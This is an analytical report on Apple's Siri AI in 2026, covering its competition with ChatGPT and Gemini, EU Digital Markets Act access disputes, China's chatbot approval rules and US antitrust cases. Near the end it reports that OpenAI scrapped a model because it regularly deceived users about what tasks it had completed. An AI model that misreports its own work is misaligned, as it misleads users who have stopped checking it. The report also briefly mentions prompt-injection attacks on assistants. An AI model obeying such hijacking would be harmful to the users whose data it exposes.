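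The researchers estimated σ at nearly zero and φ at 34 percent. A rival that every attentive person preferred would therefore get only 66 percent of users, and one that half of them preferred would get 33 percent. The model predicts that if all these obstacles disappeared, including mistaken beliefs about quality, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent, leaving Google far ahead. If Bing became the default on every browser, its share would rise by 39 percentage points, but many people would be using a search engine they liked less. The researchers value their loss at $73 per person a year.

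Quality seemed to have only a modest effect on which search engine people used. The extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some people. They noticed the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error wide enough to include no drop or a drop of about nine points. This gives some support to EMARKETER's view that Siri doesn't need to be the smartest assistant. However, a badly ordered page of links is a small nuisance compared with an assistant that moves a dinner to the wrong day.

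### How far the experiment applies to Siri

Like Bing, Siri AI has a poor reputation with many people, in this case because they used the old Siri for years. If assistants work like search engines, simply asking those people to choose would favour ChatGPT, but having them try Siri AI for two weeks would win some of them over. Apple can arrange such a trial more easily than anyone else.

The analogy doesn't hold for people in the habit of opening ChatGPT. When people's default changed from Google to Bing, they kept typing into the same address bar, and their searches went to Bing without any effort. But questions typed into the ChatGPT app don't go to Siri AI. Someone who opens the app every morning will keep doing so out of the same inattention that kept people on Bing. Inattention does help Apple with people who already press the iPhone's side button to set timers, because the same button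 now opens a far more capable assistant.

People can also use two assistants in a day much more easily than two default search engines, so Siri AI could become very popular for finding hotel numbers without ChatGPT losing any users.

Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop computers, and warn that switching could be harder on phones. Their participants were also better educated than the average American and used to taking paid surveys. These are reasons not to apply the percentages to Siri, but they are not good reasons to think that exposure and inattention have no effect on phones.

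### Copilot in Windows and Meta AI in WhatsApp

Two of Apple's competitors have already made an assistant available to a billion people or more. Microsoft added Copilot to Windows 11 in 2023 and the next year persuaded computer makers to add a Copilot key to their keyboards. In July 2025 it announced that its Copilot apps had passed 100 million monthly users across work and home use. Windows runs on more than a billion devices, so even if all those people had used Copilot through Windows, which they hadn't, there would have been fewer than one user for every ten devices. ChatGPT, which has no operating system of its own, had several times as many users each week.

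Microsoft's record is the strongest evidence that building a product into a device isn't enough to get people to use it. Microsoft built the assistant Cortana into Windows 10 in 2015 and withdrew it in 2023. Its Edge browser comes with Windows and uses Bing by default, yet most people install Chrome and search with Google. But Microsoft's assistants had a disadvantage that Siri AI doesn't, because people keep fewer of their private messages and photos on a Windows PC than on a phone.

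Meta AI may be a counterexample, depending on what its user count measures. WhatsApp has more than three billion users, and Meta put a button for the assistant on the app's main screen. Within about two years, Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI. Epoch AI thinks the integration probably explains the figure, but can't tell how many people used the assistant on purpose and how many triggered it once by accident. A single accidental tap might be enough to count someone as a monthly user.

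Apple would face the same difficulty if it published a figure for Siri AI. Since Siri now includes Spotlight, a person who only searched for the calculator app might count as an active user. The number of people who ask Siri AI at least one full question on several days a week would be a far better measure of whether Apple is competing with ChatGPT.

Time spent in the app gives an idea of how habitual ChatGPT and Gemini use has become. In November 2025, ChatGPT's users averaged 17 minutes a day, 6 percent more than in March, and Gemini's averaged about 11 minutes, more than double their March average. Siri AI might do badly on this measure even if it works well, because finding a confirmation number in five seconds is better for the user than five minutes of conversation.

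### What Apple has reported since September

Apple's autumn results are the first since the release of Siri AI, but they come too early to show much. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $114.5 billion for the quarter ending 26 September, only 12 days after the release, and mentioned Siri AI in its holiday lineup. According to MacDailyNews's notes on the earnings call, chief executive John Ternus was very pleased with Siri AI's reviews. *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026) reported that he and finance chief Kevan Parekh gave few details when asked about Siri AI's future. Ternus did call Siri "primarily request-based today", which means its use depends on people remembering to ask.

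iPhone revenue grew 17 percent, from $49.0 billion to $57.6 billion. It would be tempting to credit Siri AI, which Apple had been promoting since June, but there are better explanations. Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, points out that iPhone sales had grown by around 20 percent in each of the four quarters of the iPhone 17's run, so the growth began long before the announcement. Parekh called it the best iPhone year in every region, which includes Greater China, although Siri AI isn't available in mainland China.

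Apple has also raised its prices, and nobody outside the company knows how much the average price rose. If it rose by 8 percent, for example, Apple sold about 9 percent more phones, not 17. The holiday quarter will cover far more of Siri AI's first months, but it may not show whether Siri AI increased sales either, because shortages would hide any increase. Apple can't make enough of some products to meet demand, and new orders for the folding iPhone Duo won't arrive until the end of January.

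Any effect of the redesigned Siri on ChatGPT would be easier to see in how much people use ChatGPT's app than in how often they download it. People downloaded the app 1.9 billion times between October 2024 and September 2025, but that total doesn't fall when someone stops using the app. A before-and-after comparison of use would still be misleading, because ChatGPT's use rises and falls for many other reasons, such as a new model or the school holidays.

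Apple's exclusions happen to allow a fairer comparison. Siri AI works on a new iPhone in Britain but not in Ireland, where most people also speak English and use many of the same apps. The effect of Siri AI on ChatGPT would be roughly

effect = change in Britain − change in Ireland

where each change is in the average time that owners of supported iPhones spend in ChatGPT. If it fell by 3 percent in Britain after September and rose by 4 percent in Ireland, Siri AI would have taken about 7 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but app analytics firms estimate time spent by country and could run such a test. A second comparison, between owners of the iPhone 15 and the 15 Pro in the same country, would help to rule out differences between the two markets, although people who paid for the Pro may use more AI anyway.

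Cost is the only effect of Siri AI that Apple has acknowledged in its accounts. Parekh said cloud costs would rise as the company brought Siri AI to more customers. Apple will also treat part of each device's price as payment for Siri AI and spread that revenue over the device's life. If it assigned $10 of a phone's price to Siri AI and expected the phone to last four years, it would book $2.50 a year. Apple expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, to fall from 47.9 percent to between 45 and 46 percent in the December quarter. Herrera attributes the fall to both memory prices and Siri AI, while Snell attributes most of it to memory.

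Apple has begun looking for a way to earn the money back. Subscribers to iCloud+, originally a plan for more online storage, get a larger daily allowance of the AI features that run on servers. Someone who switches from ChatGPT's free version to Siri AI for everyday questions brings Apple extra revenue only if they use it enough to want a subscription.

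## Rules on access in the European Union, China and the United States

Siri AI's advantage in personal data depends partly on Apple denying other assistants access to the iPhone functions that Siri AI uses, and governments can change that access. EU law requires Apple to share such functions, and Apple has withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU while it argues with regulators about the terms. In China, companies need official approval before offering a chatbot to the public. American courts have dealt with the narrower issue of exclusive deals between companies that make assistants and companies that distribute them.

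### Why a Mac in Paris has Siri AI and an iPhone doesn't

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that requires very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to open certain functions to competitors. It applies only to particular services of each gatekeeper. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists four for Apple: the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS. A service usually qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission added iPadOS in 2024, although it had slightly too few users, because many businesses relied on it to reach customers.

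The Mac's and Vision Pro's operating systems aren't on the list, so Apple can offer Siri AI on those devices in the EU without giving rivals anything in return. The Apple Watch isn't on it either, but Siri AI won't work on the watch in the EU because it requires a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Developers in the EU also can't test the new Siri features for their iPhone, iPad and watch apps, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. European apps may be late in supporting Siri AI even once it arrives.

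The dispute concerns Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to give competitors free and equally effective access to any hardware or software feature of its operating system that its own services can use. Apple says this prevents it from releasing Siri AI. The European Commission replies that the law does not prohibit new products and that the decision is Apple's alone. Both describe the same condition, that Apple may release Siri AI on the iPhone if it opens the underlying functions to competitors at the same time.

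Apple could also release it now and argue about access afterwards. If the Commission then found a breach, it could fine Apple up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $42 billion based on the $416 billion Apple reported for fiscal 2025. In practice the Commission has been much more lenient, fining Apple €500 million under the DMA in April 2025 for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

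### What ChatGPT could gain on an iPhone

The European Commission has told Apple in detail how to open iOS to other companies' watches, headphones and televisions, but those decisions don't cover assistants. The Commission's decision about Google on 16 July 2026 is the best guide to what it might want for assistants. *Alphabet specification proceedings*, published by the Commission, describes 11 Android features that Google has to share with competitors of Gemini. The decision binds only Google, but it applies the same article. The table matches the main features with their nearest iPhone equivalents.

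| Function on an iPhone | What Google must allow on Android |
|---|---|
| Opening Siri with the side button | Opening a rival assistant with a long press of the home button |
| Calling Siri by name | A rival's own wake word, even with the display off |
| Onscreen awareness | Access to screen content and sensors, with the user's consent |
| The Spotlight index | One central place to search data that apps store on the device and agree to share |
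| App actions | Tasks such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting, including in Google's own apps |
| Apple's on-device models | Use of the preinstalled models, with the same performance Google's services get |
| No known equivalent in Siri AI | Working through another app's screens in the background, as a person would |

If these rules applied to the iPhone, someone could press the side button, ask ChatGPT which restaurant Ana recommended, and have it find her message and add Casa Lucía to the calendar. Only Siri can do all of this now. Google also can't require people to make a rival assistant their default before giving it this access, and must share new functions with rivals when its own assistant gets them.

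The side button is the easiest feature to open to competitors. Apple already lets people in Japan assign it to another company's voice assistant, after a Japanese law on smartphone competition took full effect in December 2025. But the button only saves users from looking for an app. Competitors would gain far more from the index and the app actions, which Apple most objects to sharing.

Apple says regulators want it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a device, including the ability to make purchases and act in any app without the user's continuing control. The Commission describes a narrower obligation, which is to give competitors features equivalent to those Apple gives its own products, if the user consents. If equivalence is the standard, Apple shouldn't have to build ChatGPT an action for buying things in other companies' apps, because Siri AI has no standard action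 for this. Siri AI also doesn't seem to operate other apps through their screens, as Gemini can on Android.

*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper that the Brussels think tank Bruegel published in July 2026, calls the draft of the Google decision "substantive and well-targeted" because the draft covers the points of access that determine whether an assistant can work properly on a phone.

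### How strong Apple's security case is

Apple argues that a hijacked assistant could steal passwords and photos or permanently change a user's files, and that the company would have to give assistants this power without essential protections. Attacks on Copilot and Gemini have shown that the danger is real, but no published evidence shows that Siri AI resists prompt injection better than those assistants do.

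Apple's stronger argument is that a competitor could send Ana's message to a server that keeps it, whereas Private Cloud Compute is designed to delete it after answering. EU data protection law would still apply, but only the user, not Ana, would have agreed to this.

Consent is also a weak protection when people don't understand what they are approving, as the dispute over Full Disk Access showed. But on the Mac, Apple kept the access available and responded to that risk with warnings and narrower permissions. This weakens its case for refusing such access on the iPhone.

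Under the DMA's limited security exception, a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its operating system or virtual assistant. The main legal question is how far this exception extends. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the Google decision, shows how narrowly the Commission read it in its earlier decision about Apple. The Commission wrote that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications and had rejected them in favour of integrity alone. Under its reading, a gatekeeper also couldn't refuse a competitor simply because it didn't trust that competitor.

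On that reading, Apple had reason to worry that it might not be able to use the exception to stop an assistant that forwards a bank's message to a stranger, because iOS would still be working perfectly. An assistant that changes system settings on a stranger's orders is different, because it arguably threatens the integrity of iOS.

The July decision gives Google more discretion over access. Google may require certification before an assistant can use five of the most sensitive features: the central store of app data, context from the screen and sensors, app actions, screen automation and control of system settings. Applicants may have to show that they have hardened their assistant against attacks on AI agents. Google can suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users.

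Wolters Kluwer criticizes this as contradicting the Apple decision. The five features are the ones a competitor most needs, and Google, or a body it approves, decides who qualifies. Conditions such as being "adequately hardened" are also much harder for a regulator to check than whether software responds to a request. The analysis suggests the Commission probably sees AI agents as riskier than headphones and watches. If so, the Commission has accepted part of Apple's argument, though in a case about Google and five weeks after Apple announced the delay.

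Apple's own solution is the Trusted System Agent, software that would stand between a competing assistant and the iPhone. Apple has published almost no detail about it. Presumably ChatGPT would send the agent a request for Ana's restaurant recommendation, and the agent would search the index and return only the matching message. This would expose much less than letting ChatGPT read everything, but it would also let Apple decide how much its competitors see and how quickly. The agent's value to them would therefore depend on rules that nobody outside the negotiations has been able to examine.

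### The argument over 18 months

Apple also proposed releasing Siri AI in the EU immediately and introducing the Trusted System Agent over 18 months. The Commission refused. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that Apple had simply asked for an exemption from its obligations for at least 18 months. "That is not an option," he said, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

Apple says the Commission rejected all of its proposals, but in June a Commission spokesperson said Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions", according to Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026). Both accounts can be true if Apple made proposals and the Commission considered none of them compliant. Without the documents, an outsider can't tell whether the Trusted System Agent was inadequate or just late.

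Protecting competition is a good reason for the Commission to refuse a delay. If Apple had released Siri AI in September on those terms, some competitors might have waited until March 2028 for full access while iPhone owners got used to Siri. The search engine experiment suggests that even two weeks with a product can win people over, so 18 months would be a very long head start.

Google's timetable makes the refusal look less even-handed. Google has until 1 August 2027 to open most of the 11 features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Gemini remains available on European Android phones throughout. This is not legally an exemption. The European Commission (2026) notes that Google has had to comply with the DMA since March 2024, and that a decision of this type explains how to comply without ruling on past conduct. But for a competitor waiting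 to use Android's app data, the effect is much like what Apple requested.

The difference may be that Gemini was already on Android phones when the Commission began its proceedings, whereas Apple asked for permission in advance. If so, the rules reward a company for releasing first and negotiating later, which seems an odd incentive for a regulator to create. A formal proceeding on Siri AI could give Apple the kind of detailed instructions Google has, and the Commission would have six months to finish it.

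### Who gains and who is waiting

The Commission says many American companies support the DMA because they benefit from it. It cites Mozilla, which reported that use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after Apple had to show people a choice of browsers. However, Firefox had few iPhone users to begin with, and a list of browsers is much simpler to provide than access to people's messages. The example supports the view that Apple's defaults held some competitors back, but it is little help in estimating how many people would give ChatGPT access to their iPhone's index.

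Consumer groups have generally wanted more choice too. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, has supported the DMA since before it became law. But for now, European iPhone owners have neither Siri AI nor a competitor with the same access. In Euronews, Markeviciute (2026) argues that the delay has turned the DMA from a debate among Brussels specialists into a consumer issue, and asks what measurable benefits the law has brought to consumers and company founders. That is a fair question, but the delay alone isn't enough to answer it, because people notice a missing feature immediately, while any benefit from better assistants would come later and be harder to trace to the law.

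Apple's motives are also disputed. In September 2025, Apple asked the Commission to repeal and replace the DMA, or at least to hand its enforcement to an independent agency (Apple, 2025). Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told The Verge that the delay is "not some sort of effort for us to be punitive", as quoted by Gadget Hacks. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg sees the delay as an attempt to pressure Brussels, according to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026).

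*Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), from the German technology site mobiFlip, goes further. It calls the DMA a pretext and suggests that Siri AI wasn't finished, citing its many missing languages. But Apple released the same beta on Macs in the EU, and it works in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, so the lack of German doesn't explain why an iPhone in Dublin or Lyon can't have it. The article's better point is that Apple could have left some functions out. Web answers and conversations need little special access to the phone. But that version of Siri would have lacked personal context, making it much like the chatbots Europeans can already download.

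### The position in December 2026

Siri AI remains unavailable on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU, and Apple has given no date. None of the announcements Apple listed under Apple Intelligence between 14 September and 13 November was about a European launch.

The tone has improved. In June Apple accused regulators of refusing "to engage constructively". *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a video call on 30 June between Cook, then still Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. The Commission had nevertheless published its blunt denial of Apple's account by mid-August, when *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) covered it. In October Apple added to its small print that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward, according to *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow,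 2026). The two sides had used that word in the summer without reaching an agreement, so it isn't much evidence of one now.

In early October Gurman thought the best case for the EU was a delay of about five months, which would mean March 2027. In November mobiFlip reported that a journalist at an Apple event had heard the outlook was more optimistic than the small print suggested. The site guesses that Siri AI will come to the EU with iOS 27.5 in spring. Neither Apple nor the Commission has confirmed this.

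Waiting has become more expensive for Apple. The HomeView, a tablet with a speaker for controlling the home, went on sale on 13 November, but not in the EU. Schwuchow links its absence there to that of Siri AI. In June Apple was withholding only software that Europeans would have received free on phones they already owned, but now it also has a device it can't sell them.

### Approval in China

China regulates both what chatbots may say and who may offer them. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, interprets this category broadly enough to include general chatbots.

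A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Human reviewers check the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and 90 percent of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. To prevent companies from passing by refusing everything, the standard allows the model to refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer, which include questions about China's political system and culture.

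The same standard required companies that build on someone else's model to use one registered with the authorities. This makes Siri AI's dependence on Google a problem, because Google doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there either. Using a Chinese partner's registered model gives Apple a much easier route to approval than asking the regulator to accept Apple's own model.

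That partner is Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba after talking to several Chinese companies. That month, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to keep its own models on the device and add Alibaba software that could filter their output to meet the government's requirements. It also reported that Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, would help with Visual Intelligence. These reports predate Siri AI, so Apple's plans may have changed.

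The delay has had political causes too. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the regulator was holding up Apple and Alibaba's applications because of the trade dispute with the United States. American officials and members of Congress had also questioned Apple about the partnership, fearing that it would help Alibaba improve its AI. A better security design therefore wouldn't be enough, because Apple has to satisfy two governments that disagree about whether the partnership should exist.

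Apple excluded devices in China from Siri AI in June, and its autumn Apple Intelligence announcements didn't include a launch there. Support for traditional Chinese is due by the end of the year, but that script is used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, wasn't among the languages Apple had promised for 2026. If China approved an Alibaba version, it would use different models from the product reviewers have tested and would filter its answers.

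### Google's remedies and the Gemini agreement

In the United States, no law gives ChatGPT a general right to the functions Siri uses. A company that wants access has to make a deal or prove in court that someone has broken competition law.

In August 2024, in a case brought by the US Justice Department, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in web search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, but he refused to ban the payments or to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In his final judgment that December, he also limited default agreements to one year.

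Mehta included Gemini because he thought chatbots might become serious competitors to search engines, and he didn't want Google to secure its position in AI by the methods it had used in search. Google can still pay Apple to put the Gemini app on iPhones, but it can't require Apple to keep out ChatGPT or Claude in return, or make its search payments depend on Apple carrying Gemini.

The January 2026 agreement under which Apple uses Google's models is different because Apple is buying technology for its own assistant. An iPhone owner who talks to Siri AI doesn't see a Gemini app or become a Gemini user. The companies described the agreement as a multi-year collaboration, which suggests they don't think the one-year limit applies to it. That seems the natural reading of a judgment about distribution. But it leaves a gap, because Google can gain influence over the assistant on every new iPhone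 without distributing any of the products the judge named.

The judgment also requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified rivals, and AI companies can apply. This data could improve the web answers of Siri's competitors, such as ChatGPT, but not their access to a user's messages. The Commission's second proceeding on Google has a similar aim in Europe. Google appealed the American judgment in January 2026 and the Justice Department appealed in February, so these terms could still change.

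### xAI's lawsuit

In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas over the agreement that had made ChatGPT the only outside chatbot built into Siri. They argued that the agreement gave OpenAI questions from a huge number of iPhone owners, which OpenAI could use to improve its models, and left competitors without a comparable source. They also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store's rankings and recommendations.

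Apple answered that the agreement wasn't exclusive and that it intended to work with other chatbot makers. It argued that competition law didn't oblige it to sign them all up at once. This argument has some force, since a company normally has to start with one partner. But if Apple took years to add another, the result for xAI could be the same as if the contract had excluded it.

In autumn 2025 Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss xAI's case. At that stage a judge mostly assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling let xAI seek evidence but didn't endorse its claims. The ruling is also more than a year old and concerns the old Siri, which passed difficult questions to ChatGPT because it couldn't answer them.

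Siri AI answers most of those questions with Apple's own models. This weakens the claim that iPhones supply OpenAI with questions nobody else can get, at least from September 2026 on, though xAI could still seek damages for the earlier period. The change doesn't give Grok any more access to the iPhone. Even if xAI won its challenge to the ChatGPT agreement completely, Grok wouldn't necessarily be able to search a user's messages or act in other apps, because OpenAI never had that access either.

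## Rivals that are also Apple's partners

People most often compare Siri AI with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which iPhone owners can also use inside Apple's Siri app. Google makes Gemini, Siri's closest counterpart on phones, and helped Apple build the models behind Siri. Apple therefore buys from one of its main competitors and distributes the other's chatbot, although people disagree about how much it competes with either.

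### Whether Siri competes with ChatGPT

Peter Kafka of Business Insider makes the boldest case that the new Siri threatens ChatGPT, though he means only the free version. He asks why anyone would use it when Siri is behind a button on the phone and can do the same things. He calls this "Sherlocking", after Sherlock, an Apple search tool that wiped out an independent one called Watson. On EMARKETER's June podcast *Apple's New Siri Crashes The AI Party*, the analyst Grace Harmon calls his argument "totally fair" if Siri works as promised. Kafka doesn't think Apple is trying to match the most sophisticated versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

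Gadjo Sevilla made his "fork in the road" remark in the same episode. He argued that people who use AI already have favourite tools for research or making images, and that Apple isn't trying to replace those tools. Apple is adding personal features for its own customers, some of whom never thought they needed AI, and may hope to turn them into paying subscribers. But if those people settle on Siri, OpenAI loses customers it might have won later.

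Apple's executives also play down the rivalry. On the day of the announcement, software chief Craig Federighi said Apple saw Siri "not as a separate chatbot" but as a conversational tool built into whatever a person is doing, as Spoonauer (2026) reported in *Craig Federighi on Siri AI*. Yet Apple announced a separate app that day, with a text box, file attachments and a list of past conversations, much like ChatGPT's.

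In October the new chief executive, John Ternus, argued that Siri doesn't need to win the race for intelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*. Harry McCracken of Fast Company had made much the same point in June, and he originated the idea that Siri only has to be the assistant people already have. Marketing chief Greg Joswiak was blunter, telling TIME that Apple's AI was for "everyday people" and not the "lunatic fringe" (MacRumors' *Greg Joswiak Says Apple Isn't Focused on Making AI for 'Lunatic Fringe'* (2026)).

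A company whose models are behind has an obvious reason to say that models don't matter much. In *Apple's New CEO Isn't Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI*, Blake (2026) reports that Ternus told Wired he really liked where Apple was and didn't want to "ship AI for AI's sake". A week later, *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) relayed a report that he had pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI roadmap. Apple hasn't confirmed the meeting, but the two positions are compatible, because a chief executive can think the current product is right for most people and still worry about the next one.

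Much of the disagreement goes away when the uses are separated.

| Use | Siri AI | ChatGPT | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick facts and web answers | Yes | Yes | Nearly complete |
| Drafting and correcting text | Yes, in most apps | Yes, mainly in its own app | Large |
| Advice and long conversations | Possible | A main use | Partial |
| Finding things in messages and photos | A main use | Only in what users share or connect | Small |
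| Controlling the phone and its apps | A main use | Very limited | Small |
| Long research and coding | Weak | A main use | Small |
| Tasks that continue in the background | No | Yes, for paying users | None yet |

Looking things up and getting help with writing were the two most common uses in Epoch AI's poll, so Siri overlaps with ChatGPT on the tasks that take up most of casual users' time. It overlaps far less on the work people pay OpenAI for. Kafka is therefore right about the free version of ChatGPT, and Sevilla is right about people who already depend on AI for research.

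The division may not last. Viticci thinks Apple typically starts with a simple product for the general public and adds features until it suits experts, which he calls trickling up. Ternus has said that Apple wants to add agentic tools to Siri AI once it is sure people understand the risks, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, is moving from answering questions to managing people's calendars and email.

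### ChatGPT inside Siri

Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2024, and Apple added ChatGPT to Siri that December. When the old Siri couldn't answer a question, it offered to send the question to ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported at the time that neither company was paying the other. OpenAI expected to benefit from reaching iPhone owners, some of whom might subscribe, and Apple got a capable chatbot while it was still building its own.

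In iOS 27, the Siri app uses Siri AI by default, and people have to choose ChatGPT themselves. To switch, the user holds a finger on the text box, taps "Ask…" and picks ChatGPT from a short menu, as Mendes (2026) explains in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. Someone who does this already knows they want ChatGPT and could open its own app almost as quickly. OpenAI has lost the questions it used to get from people who had asked Siri first without success.

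OpenAI seems to have received fewer of those questions than it hoped. In a court filing in September 2026, it called the integration a serious disappointment, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. OpenAI had expected a "halo effect" from Apple's brand and more subscriptions. A month after the launch, it cut its forecast of extra weekly users. One reason it gave was that ChatGPT was off by default and took several steps to turn on. MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) also mentions these obstacles.

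OpenAI had a motive for describing the deal as a failure. It was defending itself in the lawsuit brought by Elon Musk's companies, and a deal that hardly anyone used would be unlikely to shut out competitors. The plaintiffs had dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September without explanation but kept those against OpenAI, according to MacRumors' *Musk Drops Apple Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Siri Deal, Keeps Suing OpenAI* (2026). Still, OpenAI cut its forecast months before anyone sued, so it probably didn't invent the disappointment for the court.

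The filing also raises doubts about Apple's supposed advantage in distribution. ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot in the world and was available on millions of iPhones, but a few extra steps kept most people from using it there. OpenAI also complained that "Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*. If that is accurate, being built into Apple's devices didn't get many people to use Apple's own AI features either. But those features didn't yet include the new Siri, so the complaint is weak evidence about how many people use Siri AI.

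Apple refused OpenAI's request for two years of exclusivity in Siri, and in autumn 2025 Tim Cook said more AI partnerships were possible, according to iDrop News' *Cook Reassures Us That Siri’s AI Future Is Still on Track*. Federighi had said from the start that ChatGPT would be only one of several extensions. But the menu Mendes described in June 2026 offered only Siri and ChatGPT.

After the June announcement, The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* reported that iOS 27 would let people make a rival assistant their default. Being the default wouldn't by itself give that assistant the same access to personal data and apps that Siri has.

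### OpenAI's agent and its plans for a device

On 29 September, two weeks after Apple released Siri AI, OpenAI launched Dots, an agent in the ChatGPT app that keeps working when the user is away. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) presents it as an answer to Meta's agent Muse. Dots was at first available only with two of the more expensive plans, ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Take on Meta Muse and Grok Bot*). On 2 December OpenAI extended it worldwide to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan*).

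OpenAI says Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarizes an account by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, who tried it on his own work. His agent turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about holiday policy. It also helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the office lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton was impressed after limited testing, according to the summary. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, also used his agent more and more in the days after the launch.

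Newton's tasks needed a lot of personal data, but none of it had to come from an iPhone. Apple's control over iMessage and the Spotlight index therefore does little to protect Siri from an agent that does office work.

Dots also shows why Apple might want to wait. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots runs on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. An agent that falsely says it sent a form is worse than a chatbot that gets a date wrong, because the user is no longer checking its work. But being careful takes time. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", and Siri might not be an agent by then.

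OpenAI's other response is to build its own hardware. In 2025 it bought io, a company co-founded by former Apple design chief Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. On its own device, OpenAI would decide which data and buttons ChatGPT can use, as Apple does on the iPhone. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had used stolen trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*, 2026). The case could make it harder for OpenAI to recruit engineers, develop products and sign up suppliers, according to iClarified's *Apple Lawsuit Threatens to Derail OpenAI's Push for an iPhone Rival* (2026).

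Kafka thinks people who get used to ChatGPT may eventually decide they hardly need the rest of the phone, and buy a small AI device and a simple camera instead. The investor Gene Munster, quoted by Fortune (2026), also thinks AI could slowly weaken Apple's position in consumer hardware unless the company reinvents itself. Harmon, however, doesn't expect OpenAI to get large numbers of people to give up their iPhones, and she points to the Friend pendant, an AI companion worn around the neck.

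Harmon's view seems safer for the next few years. A new device would start without its owner's messages, photos, banking apps and contacts, and in most countries Apple has no obligation to help move them. But if people keep their iPhones and give most of their requests to another company's agent, Apple will still sell hardware while having less influence over which apps and services they use.

### Google as supplier and competitor

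Apple and Google announced their multi-year agreement in January 2026, but neither has published the price. Marcus Johnson, who hosts EMARKETER's podcast, thought it was "about a billion dollars a year", which matches Bloomberg's November 2025 report. Johnson found the amount low and wondered whether Google would ask for more if Siri became popular.

The reported $1 billion a year for Google's AI is small for both companies. It is about a quarter of one percent of Apple's revenue, or about $5 a year for each of the roughly 195 million iPhones that can run Siri AI. Google pays Apple much more to be the default search engine in Safari. In 2022 it paid $20 billion, according to court documents from the US search case.

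No one outside the companies knows whether the agreement is exclusive, or whether Apple may build future models with another lab's help. The agreement doesn't stop Google from supplying others, since Google also provides Gemini to Samsung, Apple's largest competitor in phones. Apple can evidently still offer a competing chatbot, because ChatGPT remains in the Siri app. Apple also turned down exclusivity with OpenAI, though it had less to gain from that deal.

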